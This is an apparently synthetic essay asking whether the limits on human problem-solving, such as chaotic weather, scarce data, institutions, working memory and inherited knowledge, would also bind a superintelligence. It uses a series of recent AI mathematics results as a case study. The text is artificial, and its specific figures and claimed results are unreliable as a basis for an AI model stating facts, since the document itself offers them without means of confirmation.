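# What limits human intelligence in practice, and whether the same limits would bind a superintelligence

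## The question, and how to tell which limit binds

People fail to predict, cure, build and govern things for many reasons. Sometimes they reason badly, lack a tool, or need a fact that nobody has measured yet. Some systems are unpredictable however hard anyone thinks about them, and some remedies go unused because no government will act. Which of these reasons matters most is now a practical question, because AI companies are trying to build a *superintelligence*, a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If people fail mainly because they are not clever enough, such a system could do a great deal that they cannot, but it would face many of the same obstacles if they fail mainly for other reasons.

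Weather forecasting shows how hard it can be to tell which limit binds. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon 60 days from now, and the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, does not try. According to its *Understanding long-range forecasts*, computer runs that agree about tomorrow give entirely different weather weeks or months ahead, because the atmosphere is mathematically chaotic and small differences in the starting conditions grow. At that range, forecasters can give only odds, such as the chance of a wetter season than usual.

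Shorter weather forecasts seem to be limited partly by how smart meteorologists are. In Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate*, Hannah Ritchie reports the Met Office's estimate that its four-day forecasts are now as accurate as its one-day forecasts were three decades earlier. Better methods for turning observations into forecasts explain part of the improvement. But satellites and denser weather stations also supplied better data, and faster computers let the Met Office shrink its map squares from 90 kilometres across to 1.5.

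In other cases, the problem has little to do with intelligence. A forecast for tomorrow in some poor countries may be worse than a week-ahead forecast in a rich country, although the physics of the atmosphere is the same in both. The poor countries have fewer instruments, report from them less often, and spend 15 to 20 times less per person on weather and climate information. Forecasters predicted many of the deadliest weather disasters of recent decades, but communication commonly failed, Ritchie writes.

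None of these remedies would do much to help forecast the afternoon in London. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, note that AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many standard measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. But the network they trained on real weather records stayed skilful for only 9.1 days on a common measure of air pressure. Some information survives beyond that. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a competition for machine-learning forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Entries are judged against climatology, a guess from the historical record. Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, found that beating climatology "remains challenging", though by the end of the first year ECMWF (2026) reported that more teams were doing so. This is real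 progress, but it is still far from predicting rain on a particular afternoon two months ahead.

### Intelligence and power

*Intelligence* here means a general cognitive ability to solve problems across many domains, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. This definition comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Intelligence differs from the power to change the world, which also depends on the tools available. A brilliant doctor in 1900, for example, lost patients to infections that an average doctor fifty years later could cure with penicillin.

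In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that "even unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill when interacting with the world."

Some definitions blur the distinction between intelligence and what it achieves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the Legg-Hutter score as its reference point. The score is an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones, so a more intelligent agent does better on average by definition. That leaves open how much better it would do at a particular task in our world, such as curing cancer. To ask how much intelligence helps, we have to define it separately from the results it produces.

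### Binding limits and marginal returns

Economists who study poor countries have long faced a similar problem. A country may have bad roads, bad schools, expensive credit and corrupt courts all at once, and fixing most of them may do nothing for growth. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed working down a decision tree to find the constraints that actually hold growth back. In his slides on the method, Rodrik advises pursuing the reforms with the largest direct benefit and then checking for side effects. Hausmann compares the work to a doctor's differential diagnosis, since each combination of constraints should produce its own symptoms (quoted in the forum post *What do people make of growth diagnostics*).

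A *binding limit* is the factor that would improve the result now if it were relaxed, while relaxing the others would not. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Say it has 60 single-seat planes and 100 pilots. It can put only 60 planes in the air, so hiring more pilots changes nothing. If it buys 50 more planes, it has 110, and the pilots become the binding limit.

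Amodei proposes treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, by asking about its *marginal returns*, meaning how much better a task goes when the mind doing it gets somewhat smarter and all else stays fixed. If $q(I,R)$ is the quality of the result, where $I$ is intelligence and $R$ is everything else (data, tools, time, money, permission), the marginal return to intelligence is $\partial q/\partial I$. In an air force with too many pilots, the marginal return to another pilot is zero.

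One way to judge whether a field is short of intelligence is to look at how its past discoveries were made, as Amodei does for biology. He thinks that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects were often small and scrappy. He concludes that having many more talented, creative researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

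These are reasonable things to look for, but they are weaker evidence than Amodei suggests. A scientist with one great discovery gets better students and equipment for the next, so repeated success isn't evidence of skill alone. A connection that seems obvious after 25 years may have required an instrument that used to be too expensive. Amodei also counts the years that promising work, such as mRNA vaccines, was delayed because other scientists didn't support it, but that looks more like a failure of institutions than a shortage of intelligence. The planes-and-pilots test gives clearer evidence in cases where one factor happened to change while the rest stayed the same. The comparison between rich and poor countries' forecasts comes close to such a case.

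### Ceilings and headroom

The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance that any intelligence could reach with the given information and means. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. In the notation above,

$$C(R)=\sup_I q(I,R), \qquad \text{headroom}=C(R)-q_{\text{human}}(R).$$

The ceiling depends on $R$, the data and tools available. Weather satellites raised the ceiling on forecasts without making any forecaster smarter, so a claim that people are near the ceiling applies only to a particular $R$.

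A field can also have a lot of headroom when the marginal return to intelligence is low. A chess amateur who improves slightly still loses every game to a grandmaster, but a large enough improvement would let them win. Similarly, a far smarter machine could do very well in a field where somewhat smarter people do no better than their colleagues.

Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small for two reasons. A task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at it, which they call a low ceiling. A table of scores would look similar in either case, with no machine far ahead of the best human. But people don't need help with tic-tac-toe, whereas a low ceiling leaves them with a bad result that no amount of thinking will fix.

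Heninger and Johnson list the usual reasons to expect large headroom above human intelligence before they question them. The first is that it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans had close to the maximum possible intelligence. The second is that machines already outperform people at some tasks. The third comes from Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knows every force and position in nature and can therefore predict the whole future. The coincidence argument seems right about minds, but it doesn't carry over to tasks. The ceiling of a task depends on the world as well as on the mind, so it wouldn't be odd if people had reached the ceiling on some tasks and were nowhere near it on others.

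People have also been wrong when they claimed that a limit was low. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe long-standing scepticism about forecasting the weather from past data, including one estimate that it would take some $10^{30}$ years of records. Current AI weather models train on about 40 years of records.

### Five things that intelligence does not supply

If intelligence is one factor among several, what are the others? Amodei offers a list, which he calls a guess:

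- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another in sequence, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can shorten.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. More intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
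- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could see only marginally further ahead than people and computers do today.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, clinical-trial rules, habits and governments all slow things down. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work and that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

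These limits may loosen over time. A shortage that is absolute this year may ease later if intelligence is used to build a particle accelerator, develop a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or design a better system of clinical trials. Amodei expects the limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and expects intelligence to find more and more ways around all of them except physical law. He therefore rejects both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that it would add very little because real-world data or social factors already set the pace. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising the second worry seriously, though he doubts that either fully holds that view. His middle position is plausible, but most of the disagreement is then about how quickly intelligence can get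 around the limits, which the list alone cannot settle.

### What a superintelligence would have that people lack

"Superintelligence" has no agreed meaning, and any claim about its limits depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues use a demanding one, in which an artificial superintelligence outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. This excludes systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo. More concretely, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish perhaps ten times faster or better. They specify 2010 technology because experts with later technology might build a superintelligence and have it do the work.

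Amodei's "powerful AI" sets a lower bar for the individual system, though he imagines millions of copies of it. Each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. (He repeats the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.) Heninger and Johnson mean a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, subject only to the laws of physics. Any limit that binds their machine would also bind the other two, but a limit that binds Amodei's systems might not bind a more capable one.

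Genewein and colleagues also list six advantages of digital over biological minds, all of which grow with computing power. The right-hand column below adds the human shortcoming each seems to address.

| Advantage | What it amounts to | Human shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models take in several books in seconds | Slow reading, writing and talking |
| Thinking speed | More computing power allows faster steps, or more of them in parallel | Few hours of thought per problem |
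| Memory | Larger working memory; models already memorise large parts of the internet | How little one head can hold |
| Running on any hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it runs | One brain, which ages and dies |
| Exact copying | A copy has the program and all the accumulated experience | Decades to train each expert |
| Shared experience | Copies can replay each other's records, and identical ones can pool what they learn directly | Losses in teaching and writing things down |

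Organisations already make up for some of these shortcomings. A research institute holds more knowledge than any of its members can remember, and it outlives them, so it makes sense to compare a machine with groups rather than with one person. Machines have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues grant that analog computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy, and that watching a record of someone else's actions is sometimes not enough to learn how to act. They also discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions *because* they communicate so slowly, so a machine with ample bandwidth might never need to form them. Machines seem to learn some of those abstractions from human writing, but it is unclear whether they learn enough of them.

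The advantages in the table multiply thinking and the use of existing records, but they don't supply measurements that nobody has taken. Whether they multiply results depends on which limit was binding.

### Three questions for every limit

Each candidate limit therefore faces the same three questions:

1. Does it bind humans now, including the best-organised groups of them?
2. Which machine advantage, if any, would relax it?
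3. What would remain for any mind, however capable?

In a poor country with bad forecasts, the limits that bind are instruments and money rather than theory. Faster thinking would ease the shortage of money somewhat. Ritchie cites Pangu-Weather, an AI system that matches or beats the leading agencies' forecasts while running up to 10,000 times faster, which makes it much cheaper to run. But somebody would still have to observe the local weather and get warnings to the people in its path.

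The third question is the hardest to answer in general. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that bear on it: the laws of physics, experiments that can't be simulated and so must run in real time, the resources needed to move matter, incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement, problems that take too much computation, and the limits of logic itself. This DeepMind list includes computation and logic, which Amodei's five limits do not, but it leaves out human laws and habits. That omission is reasonable in a catalogue of fundamental limits, but laws and habits are much of what stops people in practice. Genewein and colleagues also concede that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. To judge that, one has to examine each limit separately and look at how close people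 already are to it.

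## Reasoning: how far human thinking falls short of what is possible

More intelligence would relax the limit set by the brain more directly than it would any other candidate limit. How much that would help depends on how far the best human reasoning falls short of the best possible reasoning, and people disagree sharply about this.

### What holds back a single brain

A person can keep only a few items in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later revised it to about four. This is why most people cannot multiply 347 by 586 in their heads, although they know every step. With practice, people can pack more into each item. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for a few seconds. A master could rebuild most of a position from a real game, but did about as badly as a beginner when the pieces were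 placed at random.

The brain also uses a lot of energy. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, it makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the calories they burn at rest. In the cortex, 80% of the energy goes on communication. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal, doubles its energy use but speeds up the signal by only about 40%. Speed therefore grows roughly as the square root of energy, so doubling the speed would take about four times as much energy.

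Smaller neurons would sit closer together and need less wiring, but they would be noisier. Neurons signal through tiny valves called ion channels, which heat can open at random. A thick axon has enough channels that a few random openings make little difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres across, and the thinnest ones in the brain are already close to that. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from better brains rather than a hard limit. These constraints apply to neurons, though, and an engineer, unlike evolution, can start over with different components.

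People also get tired, and they make many of the same mistakes. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or to be a bank teller and a feminist. Most people chose the second, which can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Asking a larger group doesn't fix this kind of error, because averaging tends to cancel out random mistakes but not shared ones.

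### Bounded rationality

Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, built a theory of decisions on such limits. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that real people have neither the information nor the computing power to identify every option, work out all the consequences and pick the best, as economists often assumed they did. He called this limitation *bounded rationality*. People instead decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, which he called *satisficing*. Someone selling a house, for example, accepts a decent offer instead of waiting to see every offer that might come.

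A mind that stops searching early can get a result almost as good as a mind that searches longer, but still lose most contests between them. Suppose that each option is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ options is then worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so someone who looks at 9 options can expect 0.9, and someone who looks at 99 can expect 0.99. Eleven times as much searching gives a result only a tenth better. If the two compete, the one who looked at 99 will have the better option $99/108$ of the time, or about 92%.

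A superintelligence would be boundedly rational too, because any real computer is finite. Its bounds would just be wider.

### The case for large headroom

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit." Even when people work in groups and use technology, their thinking depends on brains that have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Other possible minds don't have these constraints, so some could very likely learn, reason and communicate much better than people. Carlsmith also points to the wide variation in ability among humans and between species, and to machines that already match or beat people at calculation and games.

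Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do.

These ratios compare individual parts, though, and a brain has at least $10^{14}$ connections working at once. A LessWrong post, *contra yudkowsky on ai doom*, estimates that a brain performs $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ operations in 30 years of learning, and that artificial networks trained with that much computation capture much, but not all, of human intelligence. If that is right, brains use computation rather well. Carlsmith's argument still holds, because a machine can use far more computation than a brain.

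The point at which evolution stopped increasing human intelligence tells us little about what is possible in a data centre. Even if intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that it increased until more was no longer worth having, that was the limit for an animal that had to find its own food and give birth to large-headed babies.

Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at planning, learning, deducing and so on, and explicitly not better at achieving objectives. His argument therefore doesn't establish how much room for improvement there is on any particular task.

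### The case for little headroom

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks smart people are already fairly close to the optimum. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet wrote that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, until at some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He grants that individuals aren't quite there yet and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he says people can mostly get both from tools. Chollet has doubted for years that intelligence can grow explosively, and MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered an early version of his case.

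The ratio goes back to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Stripped of its details, the definition is

$$\text{intelligence}\sim\text{average over tasks of }\frac{\text{difficulty of the new situations mastered}}{\text{built-in knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

Chollet's ratio seems to have a maximum, because nobody can learn more from data than the data contain, but it may not capture everything we care about. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether intelligence reduces entirely to efficient learning. A machine that needed a million times more examples than a person, and then outthought everyone, would score badly on Chollet's measure but still matter a great deal.

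The evidence that people are near the maximum is thin. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog reply to Chollet, Towell concedes that they are near it at learning from few examples. He notes that people score about 85% on ARC, Chollet's test of abstract puzzles, and that AI systems score much lower. That comparison is out of date. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. The model had seen vastly more data than any person, so its score doesn't refute Chollet. The human score doesn't support him either, because puzzles that people wrote for people can't show how much faster an ideal learner would learn.

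Towell's main objection is that human thinking comes close to the best possible only on some kinds of problems. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method is best across all possible problems. That is a weak argument, because the theorem averages over every possible problem, including those with no pattern at all, and our world has patterns. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for the objection. A protein's shape depends on the interactions of many parts at once, and biologists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades.

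This bears on Chollet's claim about tools. Towell points out that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about how they relate a few at a time. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is also a tool that people built, but in that case the tool does the reasoning. If "tools" includes machines that reason better than people, then people with tools may well be near the optimum, but that wouldn't show how good human reasoning is.

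Smith argues that a large group of people with computers has a similar bottleneck, because someone has to notice a pattern with a single brain and then put it into words simple enough for a colleague to follow. A machine could work with patterns too diffuse for a person to notice or explain. Smith calls these patterns "cloud laws" and gives language as his example. Researchers looked for simple principles behind language for decades with little success, and then language models learned to produce it anyway. The example is good, but it is the only one he has, and he offers economics and turbulence as guesses. He also takes Chollet's idea seriously for some tasks. A year earlier he had suggested that AI might never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending films, although it would surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics.

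Even if people are close to the optimum, closing the remaining gap could matter more than the ball example suggests. If each step in an argument is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ steps are all right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a reasoner can take about 10 steps before the chance of a mistake passes 10%, compared with about 105 steps at 99.9%. People reduce this risk by checking their work, but only where they can spot the mistake.

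### Truths beyond human concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn proposes a limit, *cognitive closure*, that no amount of speed or accuracy would remove. He thinks human minds cannot grasp some truths, including how the brain produces consciousness, just as a dog cannot understand prime numbers. In *Limits of Intelligence*, he gives the example of what it is like to be a bat. He argues that people could learn everything about a bat's brain and still not know this, because knowing it requires having similar experiences. If he is right, this limit would also bind a superintelligence, unless it could give itself those experiences.

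Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, replies that McGinn runs together two claims, that people will never find the true theory of consciousness, and that they might find it but be unable to make sense of it. Quantum mechanics, for example, baffles physicists, but they still use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Boudry also objects that McGinn considers only the bare brain. Alien visitors 40,000 years ago might have concluded that humans would never learn about bacteria or curved space-time. Our brains are biologically the same today, but writing, mathematics, instruments and other people have extended them. A dog cannot even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out, but people do understand the questions that McGinn says they will never answer.

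In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that no explanation is beyond human reach in principle, because a person with enough time and external memory can carry out any computation that a computer can. But an argument that would take a person a million years to follow is out of reach in practice, even if no single step is hard.

McGinn makes a separate argument that supports a view like Chollet's. He says that once someone knows everything about a subject, nobody can be cleverer at it, so intelligence is limited by how much there is to know. He compares reality to checkers, doubts that vastly superior aliens would be much better than us at chess, and guesses that humans are about nine tenths of the way to the limit. His claim about chess is easy to test, unlike most claims in this debate.

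### Chess

Checkers partly supports McGinn. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, lost only a few games in four decades. He must have been close to perfect play, even if most people are far from it.

Even the best human chess players turned out to be far below what is possible. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper, co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which argues that the champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Ratings are a poor measure of the gap between humans and engines. Under the Elo system, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent expects to score $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ per game, so a lead of 400 points means about 91%. But engines earn their ratings mostly against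 other engines, so the human and engine lists aren't directly comparable. Matches between humans and engines on equal terms are too one-sided to show how large the gap is.

Organisers can even the contest by starting the engine without a pawn or a piece and varying the handicap until the two sides score about equally. In 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the engine Komodo with different handicaps, including a missing pawn and some free opening moves. He drew three and lost one. More recently, a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. An engine that starts a knight down should lose to a perfect opponent, so it can win only if the human gives back more than a knight's worth of advantage through mistakes. The handicap therefore measures how much people give away, which depends on how long they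 have to think. Handicaps also show the limits of intelligence, since no engine with only a king and a few pawns would beat a grandmaster.

We can't tell from this how close the best engines are to perfect play. When a new engine beats an old one, the old one must have made mistakes, but the new one may still be making many. If two engines draw every game, they may both be perfect or both have the same weaknesses. Most experts believe perfect chess is a draw, in which case an engine could be far from perfect and still never lose. Computers have fully solved only positions with seven pieces or fewer.

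A program can also play far better than people and still be understandable to them. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, notes that people can follow most of what the superhuman program AlphaZero does, and suggests that this may depend on the domain.

### Mathematics

Mathematics also needs little besides reasoning, and it is far less confined than a board game. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a test by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best AI score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50, after Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Somebody already knew the answers to these problems,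 however, so even a perfect score would only show that a machine had caught up with the specialists.

Open problems are a better test of how much room there is above human reasoning. Early in 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős, and mathematicians verified the solution, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane.

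In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked Claude Fable 5 about the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form. It concerns maps made of polynomials, which move the points of a space around. If a number called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map doesn't flatten or fold space around any point, and the conjecture said that another polynomial map must then be able to undo it. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) gives the model's counterexample:

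$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is $-2$ everywhere. Yet $F$ sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, as anyone can check by hand, so $F$ has no inverse. The two-dimensional version is still open.

The model must have had some good way of narrowing the search, because no machine could have checked every candidate. A map of this degree in three variables has up to 360 coefficients, and even if each could only be $-1$, 0 or 1, there would be more than $10^{170}$ candidates. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, but his explanation in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* leaves out this narrowing. He says that there are a lot of polynomials, and that checking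 them is hard for people but not for machines.

The autumn's results were bigger and harder to check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for about 90 years. In November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Both came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. The table shows how far the checking had got by late November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* and, for the Jacobian result, NDTV.

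| Result | Independent checking |
|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture false in three dimensions (July) | Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, among others, confirmed it |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force (September) | A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, though its leader thinks the code does contain a solution; the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, is still reviewing it |
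| Kakeya conjecture true in all dimensions; Exponential Time Hypothesis false (October) | OpenAI released the output for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (October) | Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted it; the Lean code is public but the written proof isn't, and the other half of the prize problem is open |
| Riemann hypothesis true (November) | Specialists in Lean certified it |
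| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force (November) | Nobody outside the team can fully check it until a missing data file appears |

The check of the 17-million-line Riemann proof was unusually thorough. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked its logic.

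Few people expected this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. McGinn's "nine tenths" looks implausible, at least for mathematics.

It is less clear that the machines reasoned in ways that people could not. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had already shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis with colleagues, who are still working through it. If the proof holds up, a person was able to solve the problem unaided by AI. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the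 1990s." If Witten is right, mathematics had too few people like Balaban, a shortage that machines can fill because they can be copied.

Human understanding has fallen behind the proofs. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has yet to master much of the surrounding mathematics. The Yang–Mills committee doesn't claim to fully understand the written proof it accepted. This is close to Boudry's second possibility, in which people have the right answer but can't make sense of it, though here they may just need more time.

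Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to machines. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) argues that AI does best where data are plentiful, feedback is fast and right answers are clear. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning one depends on what the couple, their families and the caterer know and want, much of which nobody has written down.

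## Knowledge that exists but that no single mind holds

A lot of useful knowledge, such as what a wedding planner needs to know, is held by someone other than the person who needs it, or is spread across a group of people. Being cleverer wouldn't necessarily help the person who lacks it, but a machine that can read, remember and copy far more than people can might do better.

### Inherited knowledge

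The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success less to individual cleverness than to copying. Each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds a little, so after centuries a group has methods none of its members could have invented. They may not know why the methods work. In the Colombian Amazon, people spend days grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a process that removes its cyanide. A clever newcomer who skipped some steps might notice nothing wrong, because small doses take years to cause harm.

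Henrich also discusses Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left England in May 1845 to map the Northwest Passage. National Geographic's *Last Words Missing* calls it the strongest expedition ever launched in the Arctic. By April 1848, according to Historic England, 24 of its 129 men were dead and the rest had abandoned their two ships. None of them got home, and many starved. Yet the Netsilik, the Inuit of that region, lived there on seal and caribou. They knew where to find the animals and made skin clothing that kept them warm without trapping moisture.

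John Ross and his nephew James spent 1829 to 1833 in the same part of the Arctic as Franklin's later expedition and brought most of their crew home. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) compares the two expeditions and describes how the Inuit helped the Rosses.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Ross had only about two dozen men to feed, and King William Island, where Franklin's men came ashore, may not have had enough game for more than a hundred. According to an article in the CMOS Bulletin, a Canadian meteorological magazine, the men died because of where the ships spent the winter. Other expeditions sheltered close to shore, as Franklin's orders required, but in September 1846 the ice trapped his ships at least 20 kilometres from the nearest coast. If that is right, bad luck or a bad decision put the men in danger, and their ignorance of local methods only made it harder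 to escape.

A more general objection to Henrich is that copying alone can't explain how knowledge accumulates. Somebody has to think of an improvement, and other people have to judge whether it is worth copying. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts more weight on people's ability to reason about cause and effect, which lets them design a new trap instead of waiting for a lucky accident. Franklin's fate shows that clever people can't replace centuries of accumulated knowledge in a few winters, but a cleverer population might still accumulate it faster.

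*Limits to Learning*, a LessWrong post that applies Henrich's argument to AI, asks whether you would rather have immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years or an IQ of 200. The papers seem more useful, but other intelligent people have to write them, so the choice only shows that one person's cleverness is less useful than everyone else's results.

Language models already learn from more of human culture than any person can, because they are trained on a large part of what people have written. They don't learn what nobody wrote down, which in 1845 included most of what the Netsilik knew. According to the post, AI will have to add to this inherited knowledge by trial and error, as people do. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days, but it did so by playing against itself, and few other activities allow unlimited practice at no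 risk.

### The burden of knowledge

Even when knowledge is in a library, someone has to learn it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the fact that inventors have to reach the frontier of their field before they can push it forward. As the frontier moves out, they can either study for longer, which leaves less time for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on teammates. For instance, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor developed the idea of the microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

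In Jones's model, a field has depth $D$ and an inventor learns a share $b$ of it, which requires an amount of education equal to $(bD)^{\varepsilon}$. Ideas then arrive at a rate proportional to $b^{\beta}$, since broader knowledge gives the inventor more to combine. If the depth doubles and inventors study no more than before, each learns half as large a share, so, all else equal, ideas arrive at $2^{-\beta}$ times the old rate. If $\beta$ were one half, each inventor would have about 29% fewer ideas.

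Jones looked for these effects in 2.9 million US patents from 1963 to 1999 and used public records to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

| Measure | Change over time | Difference between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first invention | Up 0.66 years per decade | Almost none; about 29 in 31 of 36 fields |
| Specialisation, judged by how rarely lone inventors switch fields between patents | Up about 6% per decade | Higher where a patent builds on more earlier patents |
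| Inventors per patent | 1.73 in 1975, 2.33 in 1999 | 1.41 for amusement devices, 2.91 for drugs |

Surprisingly, people in deep fields don't start inventing later than people in other fields. Jones argues that few people would enter a field that took much longer to learn unless it also paid more, so people in deep fields specialize more narrowly instead of starting later.

Among patents from the same years, those that build on more earlier work have larger teams. Other changes, such as cheaper communication or more generous sharing of credit, could have made teams larger over time, but they don't explain this difference. Jones finds it within fields as well as between them, so it isn't only that some fields, such as drug research, need big laboratories. The age figures are weaker evidence, because the inventors whose ages he could find were not a random sample.

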